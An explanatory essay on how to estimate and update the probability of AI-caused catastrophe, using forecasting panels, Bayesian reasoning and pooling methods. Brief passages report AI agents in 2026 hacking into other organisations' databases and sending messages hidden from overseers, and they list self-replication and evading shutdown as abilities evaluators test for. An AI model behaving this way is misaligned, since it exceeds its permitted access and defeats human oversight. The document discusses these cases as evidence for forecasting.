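Someone who puts the probability of AI-caused doom at 4% is about to read a major report on AI risk, and expects it to leave them at either 8% or 2%, with equal chances. Their present figure should be 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 2%, or 5%. Under conservation of expected evidence, a person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is.

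Carlsmith's 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* explains that a person can sometimes predict the direction of their next revision, contrary to a common misunderstanding. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and opens the newspaper to check. Their confidence has a 99% chance of rising by one percentage point and a 1% chance of falling by 99. The direction is easy to predict, but the average change is zero.

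The rule also limits large rises. A person should never think there is more than a 1 in 10 chance that their probability will later grow tenfold, or more than a 1 in 2 chance that it will double. If the chance were higher, the average of their possible future probabilities would exceed their present one. When Smith was at 1%, he should have seen no more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. If he had thought there was a 30% chance that capable, obedient agents would arrive and take him to 10%, he should already have been at 3% or more.

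Carlsmith applied this reasoning to his own estimates. In 2021 he gave 5% to doom by 2070 and 65% to people being able to build the kind of AI that could cause it. This implied that he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe if such AI arrived. When he imagined facing a machine that outdid humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he concluded that 5% had been too low. Anyone can try this by picturing the headline that would worry them most, writing down the probability of doom they would then give, and multiplying it by the chance of seeing the headline. If the product is higher than their current probability of doom, their estimates are inconsistent.

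Repeated increases aren't always a sign of error. Carlsmith describes someone in a boat who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them. Their risk of dying is 8%. A mile downstream they will either see a sign saying "No waterfall", which takes the risk to zero, or see no sign, which takes it to 10%. They will probably see no sign and become more worried. Someone who thinks that advanced AI is likely but will probably turn out fine is in a similar position, and their P(doom) can rise gradually as AI improves. With the same numbers, becoming certain that advanced AI is coming would justify an increase from 8% to 10%, but not to 50%.

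Conservation of expected evidence doesn't fully cover awareness growth, because nobody can average over a pathway they haven't thought of. But a person who has found a new danger each of the last three times they thought hard about AI should expect to find another, and can allow for it now by increasing the residual probability they assign to unidentified pathways.

The rule also doesn't require anyone to keep an old figure. Carlsmith says a person who gave 0.1% last year and now believes 10% should just say "oops". A surprisingly large rise is a reason to check both figures, and the old one may be wrong.

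### A search that finds only dangers

If someone spends a weekend looking for ways AI could kill people, knowing that they will raise their estimate whatever they read, they aren't testing it fairly. They would find alarming scenarios whether the true risk was 1% or 20%, so the number of scenarios they find has a likelihood ratio close to 1. An individual scenario may still belong on the list, but the new total will be too high because they didn't also look for things that might prevent a catastrophe.

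Richard Smith (2026), in *(Somewhat) More Optimistic*, describes working on a book called *Artificial Intelligence and Human Extinction Risk*. In December 2025, each new piece of evidence seemed to him more damning than the last. Events may have been unusually bad that month, but someone researching a book on extinction risk will come across a lot of bad news in any month.

Noah Smith's conversations with AI models are a clearer case. He told Shapira that the models' estimates started at 1.5% and rose no higher than about 10% after he "badgered" them with reasons for worry. His figure is therefore close to the highest he could get from them. If he had argued just as hard in the other direction, he might have lowered their estimates to, say, 0.3%. The midpoint between 0.3% and 10% in log odds is about 1.8%, close to the models' starting estimate.

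The remedy is to search just as hard for safeguards. Suppose a person at 4% finds two new pathways that each add 1 percentage point, raising the total to 6%. They then spend as many hours studying DNA order screening, faster vaccines, limits on what agents may do, and the mistakes attackers tend to make. If they conclude that factors they had not allowed for would stop a third of the catastrophes on the list, the total returns to 4%. Nobody can list every safeguard either, so a person who reserves some probability for unknown dangers should also allow for unknown protections.

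A fall in P(doom) needs as much scrutiny as a rise. The forum post *My AI Vibes are Shifting* lists several ways in which the risks have changed and lowers P(doom) from 5% to 1%. A reader commented that it wasn't clear why the changes added up to that fall. It divides the odds by more than five, so the list would need to contain strong evidence, or the author would need to explain what was wrong with the 5%.

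### Sorting Noah Smith's tenfold rise

Smith raised his probability of doom from 1% to 10% for two different kinds of reasons. His observations of AI agents gave him new evidence, and he also began considering scenarios he had neglected, which is awareness growth.

Smith's addition in February of a scenario in which people starve after farm software fails reflects almost entirely awareness growth. He said he should have thought of it in 2023, because it is the plot of E. M. Forster's famous story "The Machine Stops" (1909). The abilities of coding agents were a real discovery, because they depended on technical advances that didn't exist in early 2023.

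Smith also changed his method, by his account to Shapira. After questioning the AI models, he looked at a 2023 survey of AI forecasters and saw one cluster of answers near 0% and another near 10%. He decided that people should act as if the second group was right. That reasoning is sound for deciding whether to buy insurance, but not for estimating a probability. Someone who thought the two groups equally likely to be right would estimate about 5%.

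The next table shows one possible way to divide the rise. The two middle totals are invented, because Smith gave no figures for the steps in between.

| Step | Total | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Old figure for collapse | 1% | – |
| He considers the neglected routes, using only what he knew before | 3% | 3.1 |
| He learns how capable and obedient agents are | 5.8% | 2 |
| He adopts the figure of the more worried forecasters | 10% | 1.8 |

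The awareness step has to come first. The news that agents follow orders would have been reassuring to someone thinking only about a superintelligence with its own goals, but it became alarming once Smith was also thinking about murderous people.

With these numbers, the first two steps are justified and the third is not, so Smith should have stopped at about 6%. If he would already have said 8% after the first step, most of the rise corrected an old oversight. If he would still have said 1%, the evidence about agents had to multiply his odds by about six just to reach 5.8%, which is a large update to base on software that mostly writes other software. A reader who wants to adopt Smith's revision can fill in the two middle rows with their own numbers, and may find that their earlier estimate already included one of them.

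### Whether rogue agents raise or lower the estimate

Smith told Shapira that seeing AI agents go off track lowers his P(doom), for two reasons. First, he most fears a person who wants to kill everyone, and an AI that doesn't do exactly what it is told is less useful to that person. He compared such an AI to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer credited with preventing a nuclear retaliation. Second, small disasters warn society about large ones. He said nobody in America monitored sales of explosive fertiliser until Timothy McVeigh used it to kill more than a hundred people in 1995, although anyone could have foreseen the danger.

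Only the first reason is about evidence. Suppose two people both have a P(doom) of 10% and think there is an even chance that advanced AI will be obedient. One worries mainly about misuse and the other mainly about misalignment. An agent then seriously violates its instructions, which both consider twice as likely if advanced AI will be disobedient than if it will be obedient. Both therefore raise their probability of disobedience from 1/2 to 2/3.

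| | Worried about misuse | Worried about misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if AI obeys | 19% | 2% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 1% | 18% |
| Total before the incident | 10% | 10% |
| Total after the incident | 7.0% | 12.7% |
| Total if people respond and cut every risk by a quarter | 5.3% | 9.5% |

The incident's likelihood ratio for catastrophe is about 0.7 for the first person and 1.3 for the second. Smith's claim is therefore coherent, but his conclusion doesn't hold for someone who thinks misalignment is more likely than he does.

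The warning effect, in the last row, works differently because the incident causes people to act in ways that lower the risk. In this example, a response that removes more than about 21% of the risk brings even the second person's estimate below 10%. But if their original 10% already assumed incidents and reactions to them, only a stronger reaction than they expected should lower it.

Smith's view is consistent with conservation of expected evidence. If disobedience lowers his estimate, obedience has to raise it, and he says that long stretches of obedient work by agents alarmed him. By the same rule, people who raise their estimate after every incident have to lower it when agents behave well. It is inconsistent to accept observations as grounds for concern but only theoretical arguments as grounds for comfort, as someone Carlsmith recalls overhearing in 2018 did.

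The incidents of 2026 fit Smith's first reason poorly. According to *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, AI systems hacked into other organisations' databases and sent one another messages that their human overseers couldn't see, while admitting that such actions were wrong. These systems did not behave like Petrov, and an agent that breaks into a computer system to finish its task could be very useful to a terrorist, whereas one that refuses to make a virus would frustrate him. The incidents also show what agents are capable of, which is bad news on either view. In Smith's second-ranked scenario, an agent makes a virus because it misunderstands an instruction, so evidence that agents are unreliable should raise that part of his estimate.

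The second reason for the change has more support. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* argues that the incidents make it less likely that intelligence brings moral goodness, which raises the risk. But because the incidents were visible and people reacted, it also gives a higher chance, now 30%, that people would catch a misaligned AI in time. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to help slow the pace of development. In June the government had temporarily restricted access to two Anthropic models, though out of concern that foreign adversaries would use them for cyberattacks.

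The post goes too far in saying that the past year has disproved the fear of a sudden jump from harmless to unstoppable AI. We would expect minor incidents with today's systems if danger grows gradually, but they could also come before a jump. The likelihood ratio in favor of the gradual view is therefore modest.

It also matters whether the response affects the pathway in question. In Smith's example, a fertiliser bomb led to controls on fertiliser. A hacked database may lead to tighter limits on what agents can do online, which would make it harder for an AI to escape human control and might stop a terrorist's agents from setting up a shell company. Those limits won't make laboratories screen their DNA orders, however. A forecaster can raise the misalignment entries because the agent disobeyed, raise the misuse entries if it showed a new ability, and then lower whichever entries the response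 affects. A statement or promise should count for much less than a rule already in force.

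## Comparing the total with other people's forecasts

A person who has settled on a total can compare it with specialists' and experienced forecasters' estimates for the same event. They should be able to explain any gap, though a gap doesn't prove that anyone is wrong. If they can't explain it, they should probably move their total part of the way towards the other estimates.

### The main forecasts since 2022

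The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) considers the same event as most of the examples so far, the death of more than 10% of people. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched LEAP in November 2025 with 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. The panel also includes superforecasters and members of the public. In LEAP's ninth round of questions, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period, so a famine that took fifteen years to kill that many would not count.

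The institute's tournament, held from June to October 2022, asked about the same event and about extinction. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports the results and a much higher estimate that nine forecasters made in 2023. Harford describes a newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), which involves Philip Tetlock and uses AI systems to make the forecasts. Liam Robins, the student who raised his own figure from 3.38% to 17.42% in a year, quotes the LEAP superforecasters' medians given below.

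| Forecasters | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2050 | 1% if progress is slow, 5% if rapid |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2050 | 0.88% |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | 2.4% |
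| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | 2.1% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AIRO's AI systems, 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Under 5% |
| Nine forecasters, 2023 | AI kills most of humanity | 2200 | 30.5% |

The experts' figures depend on how fast AI progresses, so a reader has to weight them by how likely each speed is. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and treats everything else as slow, gets 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.8%, by 2050.

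Splitting the forecast this way also helps show where forecasts disagree. One person in an earlier example gave catastrophe by 2050 a 25.6% chance if progress is fast and 3.0% if it is slow, for a total of 7.5%. That is about four times the 1.8% forecast, though both give fast progress a 20% chance. Most of the gap comes from this person's 25.6% estimate, so that is the one to reconsider.

The superforecasters' median for 2100 hardly changed between 2022 and 2026, although AI improved a great deal. Their median for 2030 rose from 0.01% to 0.1%, even though fewer years remained. If the 2022 and 2026 groups are comparable, superforecasters now expect the danger to come sooner but don't think it is much larger. The 2022 medians also imply that nearly one in five AI catastrophes would kill everyone, compared with about one in a hundred for engineered pathogens.

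The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses. She has written that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than the nine forecasters, but that we can learn little about the world from such scattered predictions. Some of the scatter comes from comparing different events. At a constant yearly risk, the superforecasters' 2.1% by 2100 becomes about 4.7% by 2200. That figure is for killing a tenth of humanity, and killing most of it is harder, so on the same event the superforecasters would be even further below the nine forecasters' 30.5%. Véliz is right about this gap, because the different definitions can't explain it.

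Specialists disagree too. In a December 2024 survey of researchers that Hanania discusses, the median probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%. The middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%, a 33-fold range in odds.

### Whether AI can be separated from other causes

Assuming rapid progress, the median LEAP expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated the share of the total risk that each respondent attributed to AI. The median share was about two thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress.

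Respondents who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others disagreed and considered the main non-AI routes large risks even without AI. Two people could therefore expect the same wars and pandemics but report different figures for AI, for example if one counts any war in which the armies use AI and the other counts only wars that would not have happened without it.

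The medians suggest that AI's share rises mainly because the experts think rapid progress adds catastrophes, not because they relabel ordinary wars and pandemics as AI-caused. Relabelling would shrink the risk from other causes, but that risk is about 5 percentage points in both scenarios. With rapid progress, the total is 15% and AI accounts for 10 points of it. With slow progress, AI's 2% is about 30% of the total, so the total is nearly 7%. Subtracting medians is only a rough method, however.

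AIRO's systems put the risk from any cause at 8.5% by 2050. In 2022, superforecasters put it at 9% by 2100, according to a copy of the tournament's announcement on Longterm Wiki. AI made up about a quarter of that risk. Anyone whose P(doom) is higher than these totals may have counted disasters that would have happened without AI.

The LEAP groups also differ over smaller disasters, but in the opposite direction. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. So the superforecasters expect accidents but think very few will grow. Their medians imply that if such an event happens, the chance of a catastrophe on the largest scale is about 1 in 80, while the experts' weighted 1.8% implies about 1 in 34. Some respondents expected early disasters to lead to protective rules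 before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

Respondents placed deliberate use of AI as a weapon only in the second tier of expected causes of these smaller events, alongside transport accidents. This is weak evidence against Noah Smith's ranking, because a faulty power grid can easily kill 50 people, while a virus is one of the few things that could kill 800 million.

### How a form can change a small probability

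Suppose 100 people answer a question about extinction. Sixty think the chance is 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000, and forty think it is 3%. The median is 0.02% and the average is 1.2%. If the form accepts only whole percentages, the sixty have to write either 0% or 1%. If they all write 1% because they don't consider extinction impossible, the median rises 50-fold and the average rises to 1.8% without anyone changing their mind.

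Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.0001%, or one in a million, for extinction by AI before 2030. They could not have given that answer on a form that accepted only whole percentages. A median of 1% from such a form may mean "one in a hundred" or just "very unlikely", so readers need to know which answers a form allowed to interpret its results.

Writing an estimate both as a percentage and as "1 in N" is a useful check. Someone who is comfortable with 0.5% but not with "1 in 200" hasn't settled on a probability. It also helps to choose between 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and so on before adjusting within that range, because these all fall within the first percentage point of a scale from 0% to 100%.

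### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the other expected advanced AI to be an agent that develops a drive to preserve itself.

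The less concerned respondents also tended to know less about AI safety research. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people) thought that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the concern may have come first. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with different goals will pursue similar subgoals such as self-preservation, also accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages, some of which warned about advanced AI,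 and found no clear change in their opinions. Five minutes of reading may be too little to change anyone's mind, but this was the only direct test of whether information makes people more worried. Only about one in ten of the people contacted took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship.

None of the nine statements Field asked about mentions a person using AI to do harm. Somebody can hold the tool view and still have a high P(doom), as Smith does, because an obedient AI would be useful to a murderer. An expert's confidence that people could switch an AI off is a reason to lower the entry for misaligned AI, but almost no reason to change the entries for misuse.

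### Mixing one's own figure with a panel's

Robins began both estimates with an inside view, the figure he would give if he ignored other forecasters. In 2025 this was 37.5%. He multiplied it by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters saw little risk, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed calm. The result was 3.38%.

Robins called these numbers Bayes factors, another name for likelihood ratios, but he multiplied the probability, not the odds, by them. Applied correctly, they turn odds of 3:5 into 0.054:1, a probability of 5.1%. Shapira, in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, also objected to the factors themselves. People would have observed that humanity had survived so far whether or not it was about to die out, so this observation has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Shapira added that anyone could think of further factors that would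 push the probability back up. Robins conceded some of this and ended the debate at 8%.

The weighted average that Robins used instead in 2026 is an example of linear pooling. With a weight w on the panel,

pooled probability = w × panel's probability + (1 − w) × own probability

With Robins's 60% weight on the superforecasters, this is 0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22%, or 17.4%. The main alternative, log-odds pooling, averages the logarithms of the odds, which amounts to

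pooled odds = (panel's odds)^w × (own odds)^(1 − w)

The superforecasters' odds are about 1:113 and Robins's are about 1:1.37. With the same weights, the pooled odds are about 1:19.3, or 4.9%, so Robins's choice of formula changed the answer by a factor of 3.5. He acknowledged that he could have adjusted his figure logarithmically and that the 60% weight was largely arbitrary.

The next table keeps Robins's inside view and the 60% weight but varies the panel's figure.

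| Panel's figure | Linear pooling | Log-odds pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% (superforecasters, by 2100) | 18.3% | 8.7% |
| 0.88% (superforecasters, by 2050) | 17.4% | 4.9% |
| 0.01% (invented) | 16.9% | 0.35% |

Linear pooling can't give a result below 16.9%, which is 40% of Robins's own estimate, so once the panel's figure is low, its exact value hardly matters. With log-odds pooling, a single absurdly low figure can pull the result close to zero, and a panel figure of exactly 0% would make it zero.

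When the forecasts are close together, the method of combining them matters much less. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) took the geometric mean of its members' estimates of 10%, 10%, 40% and 12% for a third world war, which gives 15%. A simple average gives 18%, and averaging the log-odds gives 15.5%.

Linear pooling makes sense if a person thinks one of the two figures is right but doesn't know which. Log-odds pooling makes more sense if both figures are noisy estimates of the same thing, and the odds each implies are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Robins's reasoning fits the linear method better, because he would defer almost completely to the superforecasters if they were well calibrated but suspects they are biased about AI.

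Even so, Robins and the superforecasters might both be wrong, so he could split the remaining 40% evenly between his own figure and the LEAP experts' 5% for rapid progress. The total would be 0.6 × 0.88% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.2 × 42.22%, or about 10%.

The two inputs also describe different events. The superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, by any route. Robins's inside view is mainly about what happens after people build human-level AI, so it leaves out terrorist attacks that use weaker systems. He notes that doom can mean extinction alone or also include a permanent dictatorship, which might kill few people, but he doesn't say which meaning he used for his 42.22%.

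He would need to convert one figure before pooling. Suppose he thinks three quarters of the outcomes behind his 42.22% would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and nine tenths of those would happen by 2050. His comparable figure is then 42.22% × 0.75 × 0.9, or 28.5%, before he adds anything for misuse. This lowers the linear total from 17.4% to 11.9%.

### How far to defer

Superforecasters earned their reputation through skill at short-range questions. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the 2022 tournament with its organisers, notes that there is limited evidence this skill extends to AI or long-range questions.

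The superforecasters' record on AI progress is poor. In 2022 they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the tournament's experts gave 8.6%. It did so in July 2025. In the summer of 2026, superforecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems (famous open problems in mathematics) that year. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cites this as another failure. It also reports that some experts defend the forecasters by arguing that AI's abilities tend to improve together, so several bad forecasts may amount to one mistake about the speed of progress.

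The olympiad result has a likelihood ratio of 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7, in favour of the experts. Someone who had thought the superforecasters were four times as likely as the experts to be the better guide to AI progress should now think the two groups are about equally likely to be. Robins lowered the superforecasters' weight from 80% to 60%, partly because of this result.

Someone who distrusts a panel's forecast of AI progress can still use its estimate of how dangerous rapid progress would be. With the LEAP experts' conditional figures, a person who gives rapid progress a 70% chance gets a 3.8% chance of doom by 2050, and a person certain of rapid progress gets only 5%. Underestimating AI progress therefore can't explain most of the gap between the panel and Robins, who also disagrees with it about what very capable AI would do.

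However, forecasters who have repeatedly failed to foresee what AI can do may also fail to imagine the harm it could cause, even when asked to assume rapid progress. This is a good reason for a person to give their own reasoning some weight, but the case for giving it most of the weight would be stronger if they had a good forecasting record themselves.

Deferring to superforecasters also means choosing which ones. In the forum comment *This 25% forecast is an order of magnitude different from the Metaculus*, a reader asks why one group of skilled forecasters put a risk at 25% when the Metaculus crowd had it at 2% to 2.5%. The 0.12% that Robins treated in 2025 as the view of superforecasters in general came from the sceptical side of a study that deliberately brought together people who disagreed, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*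 explains.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would not defer to any of these figures. In October 2026 they republished their 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that today's estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones. Narayanan nevertheless advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable, because he and Kapoor object to forecasts of existential risk, not to forecasting in general. If they are right, a panel's median can't show that a person's P(doom) is correct, though it can still show that other informed people answered the same question very differently.

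### Asking an AI model

According to Astral Codex Ten, specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. P(doom) is harder to forecast because it is long-range and usually conditional. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. AI forecasters and human superforecasters have both underestimated AI progress. AIRO's figures may share that error, so their agreement with the human panels is only weak confirmation.

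Smith argued with AI models and raised their estimates of the probability of doom from 1.5% to about 10%, but the arguing might have produced that result whether or not the danger was real. Suppose a persistent user could raise a model's estimate to 10% nine times out of ten if the danger were real, and eight times out of ten if it weren't. The likelihood ratio would be 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which would raise a 2% probability to about 2.2%.

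Instructing a model to adopt other people's views doesn't help either. Staff at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that when a model is told to adopt the views of people who expect very fast progress, it just raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what those views imply.

A better way to ask is as follows:

1. State the event, the deadline and any condition in full, and don't reveal your own figure.
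2. Put the same question in several new conversations and write down the first answers.
3. In one new conversation, give the best case for a higher figure. In another, give an equally long and careful case for a lower one.
4. Ask for the reasons, and check whether the answer depends on a long chain of stages.

The wording in the first step matters because answers to slightly different questions often can't be compared directly. In December 2026, Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* described asking Metaculus's Autocast tool whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. An answer to that question can be compared with LEAP's figures for 10% of humanity only as a lower limit.

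The fourth step guards against the multiple-stage fallacy, which AI forecasters can commit too. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system made by the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the US would halve by 2040. After five minutes of research it answered 7%, reasoning that a series of requirements would all have to be met. That may be a good estimate, but a user should ask again with fewer stages to see whether the answer changes.

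The third step shows how far a model's answer depends on the user. If the case for danger and the case for safety move its odds by similar factors in opposite directions, its answers mostly reflect whichever case the user argued, and its first answer is still the best summary of the model's view. But suppose its answer is 1.5% at first, 8% after the case for danger and 1.2% after the case for safety. The case for danger moved it much further, so a person could reasonably use the midpoint in log-odds between 8% and 1.2% instead, which is about 3%.

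When several language models agree, their forecasts should count as little more than one forecast, because the models were trained on much the same text. If someone's own probability is 6% and they give the models' shared forecast of 1.5% a weight of 20%, their updated probability would be 5.1% with linear pooling or 4.6% with log-odds pooling.

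## Recording the estimate and revising it as evidence arrives

A one-page record saves a person from having to reconstruct an old estimate, as Noah Smith tried to do. It also commits them, before any news arrives, to what would change their mind.

### The one-page record

The figures in this example are invented, apart from the panel's.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 5 December 2026 |
| Event | AI causes the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years |
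| Deadline | End of 2050 |
| Chance of fast AI progress | 25% |
| Overlap | Each catastrophe counts once, under whatever started it; the product formula combines the entries |
| Total from the entries | 8.3% |
| Outside weight | 50% on the LEAP experts, who give 2.0% if fast progress has a 25% chance |
| Figure to report | 5.1% |

The rest of the page lists the pathways and the observations that would move each one.

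| Pathway | Probability | Would raise it | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 3% | Evaluators find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | They look for these abilities until 2030 and don't find them |
| Pandemics that people start | 4% | By the end of 2028, a panel of biologists concludes that AI could help a small group cause a pandemic on this scale | No panel concludes this by then |
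| Robot forces that people command | 0.2% | One system commands most of a major army's armed drones | Major armies keep their command systems separate |
| Infrastructure failures | 0.3% | A software fault cuts off food or power to 100 million people for a week | Large power grids run safely for a week without their AI software |
| Residual | 1% | A new pathway turns up that deserves 0.5% or more | Two yearly searches find nothing new |

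The overlap line matters because someone who forgets that "misaligned AI" included viruses released by an AI may count them again under pandemics. The outside weight needs its own line because new figures from a panel can change the total even if the person's own view stays the same.

### Choosing what to watch for

People tend to pick dramatic observations, such as an AI seizing a city, that would change anyone's mind but are so unlikely that waiting for them teaches almost nothing. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find better ones. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, then named an event that would raise that probability a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often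 2030. Assuming that event had happened, they named a later one, and so on. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions.

They scored each question by how much uncertainty its answer would remove on average. The uncertainty in a probability p is

H(p) = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

which is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. If C is the event in the question, the score is

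1 − [P(C) × H(p if C happens) + P(not C) × H(p if it doesn't)] / H(p)

Scores range from 0%, meaning the answer would not change the estimate, to 100%, meaning it would settle whether the catastrophe happens.

Suppose the owner of the record gives the biologists' finding a 30% chance. The finding would raise the pandemic entry from 4% to 7.7%, and its absence would lower the entry to 2.4%. By conservation of expected evidence, the average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, must be 4%. The finding scores 4.1%, while an observation that would raise the entry to 60% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening scores 0.8%.

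Eight superforecasters supplied the probabilities for the study. On average, the new questions about events by 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The highest-scoring question for 2030 was whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. It scored 3.6%, but mostly because of one forecaster, who gave it a 0.5% chance and would have raised their probability of doom from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The superforecasters agreed more broadly on a question about whether experts would consider extinction-level pathogens feasible fairly soon and at low cost. They gave that a 39% chance on average and said it would roughly double their estimates of doom. A well-known bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2030 scored only 0.3%.

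With eight forecasters, the ranking of individual questions is unreliable, and none of the differences between the questions was statistically significant. Five experts who were more worried about AI also answered the pathogen question, and said a positive answer would lower their estimates by about a fifth on average. This is a reason for people to choose observations that would change their own estimates rather than copy a list.

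### Two groups that spent weeks failing to agree

Liam Robins's old figure of 0.12% came from Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The study involved 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the two sides read, argued and looked for questions about the years to 2030 whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried expert spent 31.

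At the start of the debate, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and the median worried expert gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence, since three of the six worried experts who lowered their figures credited new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

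The question that would narrow the gap most was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the pair of opponents in the middle of the range, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, worried | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
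| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. The researchers calculated that the answer would remove 5.35% of the disagreement on average, shrinking the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48. The percentage comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement; averaging the gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7. The finding would widen the gap, because Yael would react much more strongly than Blake. The gap would narrow only if the evaluators found nothing and Yael became a little less worried.

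Other questions would settle less of the disagreement between the middle pair. A hundredfold drop within one month in the computing power needed for a leading result would settle 1.4% of it on the same measure. Learning whether at least three of five named alignment researchers had said by 2030 that they had halved their P(doom) would increase the disagreement by about 10%. The median worried expert's estimate would fall to 6% if they had and rise to about 32% if they hadn't, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds, so both groups would learn most from people who already shared their views.

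### The question that mathematics has answered

One question was whether AI would be responsible, by 2030, for solving a Millennium Problem, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or the Collatz conjecture. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, Hindustan Times reports. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the hypothesis is both a Millennium Problem and part of Hilbert's eighth problem, and that Claude made advances beyond Alpöge's command of some of the mathematics. The proof therefore meets the question's requirement that AI supply the key pieces. Most of the other questions run until 2030.

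Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Yudkowsky comparing the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. But the participants in the 2023 study had said in advance that such a result would hardly change their estimates. The median sceptic's estimate would be 0.12% with the result and 0.10% without it. The result would very slightly lower the median worried expert's estimate, which would be 20% with it and nearly 24% without it.

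Anyone who made such a commitment and now feels alarmed has reason to work out what they overlooked. They may have a good answer, since participants spent only about ten minutes on each of these forecasts and the question covered a single solution, whereas AI has solved hundreds of long-standing problems since September. Those hundreds of solutions are stronger evidence of fast progress than one proof. Understanding AI also raises the opposite possibility, that an AI able to prove the hardest theorems might still struggle to plan a wedding.

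### Evidence about one pathway and evidence about several

Suppose the panel of biologists named in the record reports in 2028 that AI could help a small group cause an enormous pandemic. The record's owner had judged this finding twice as likely if the world was heading for such a pandemic as if it wasn't. If the recorded estimate was 4%, the odds were 1:24. The finding doubles them to 1:12, which is a probability of 1/13, or about 7.7%.

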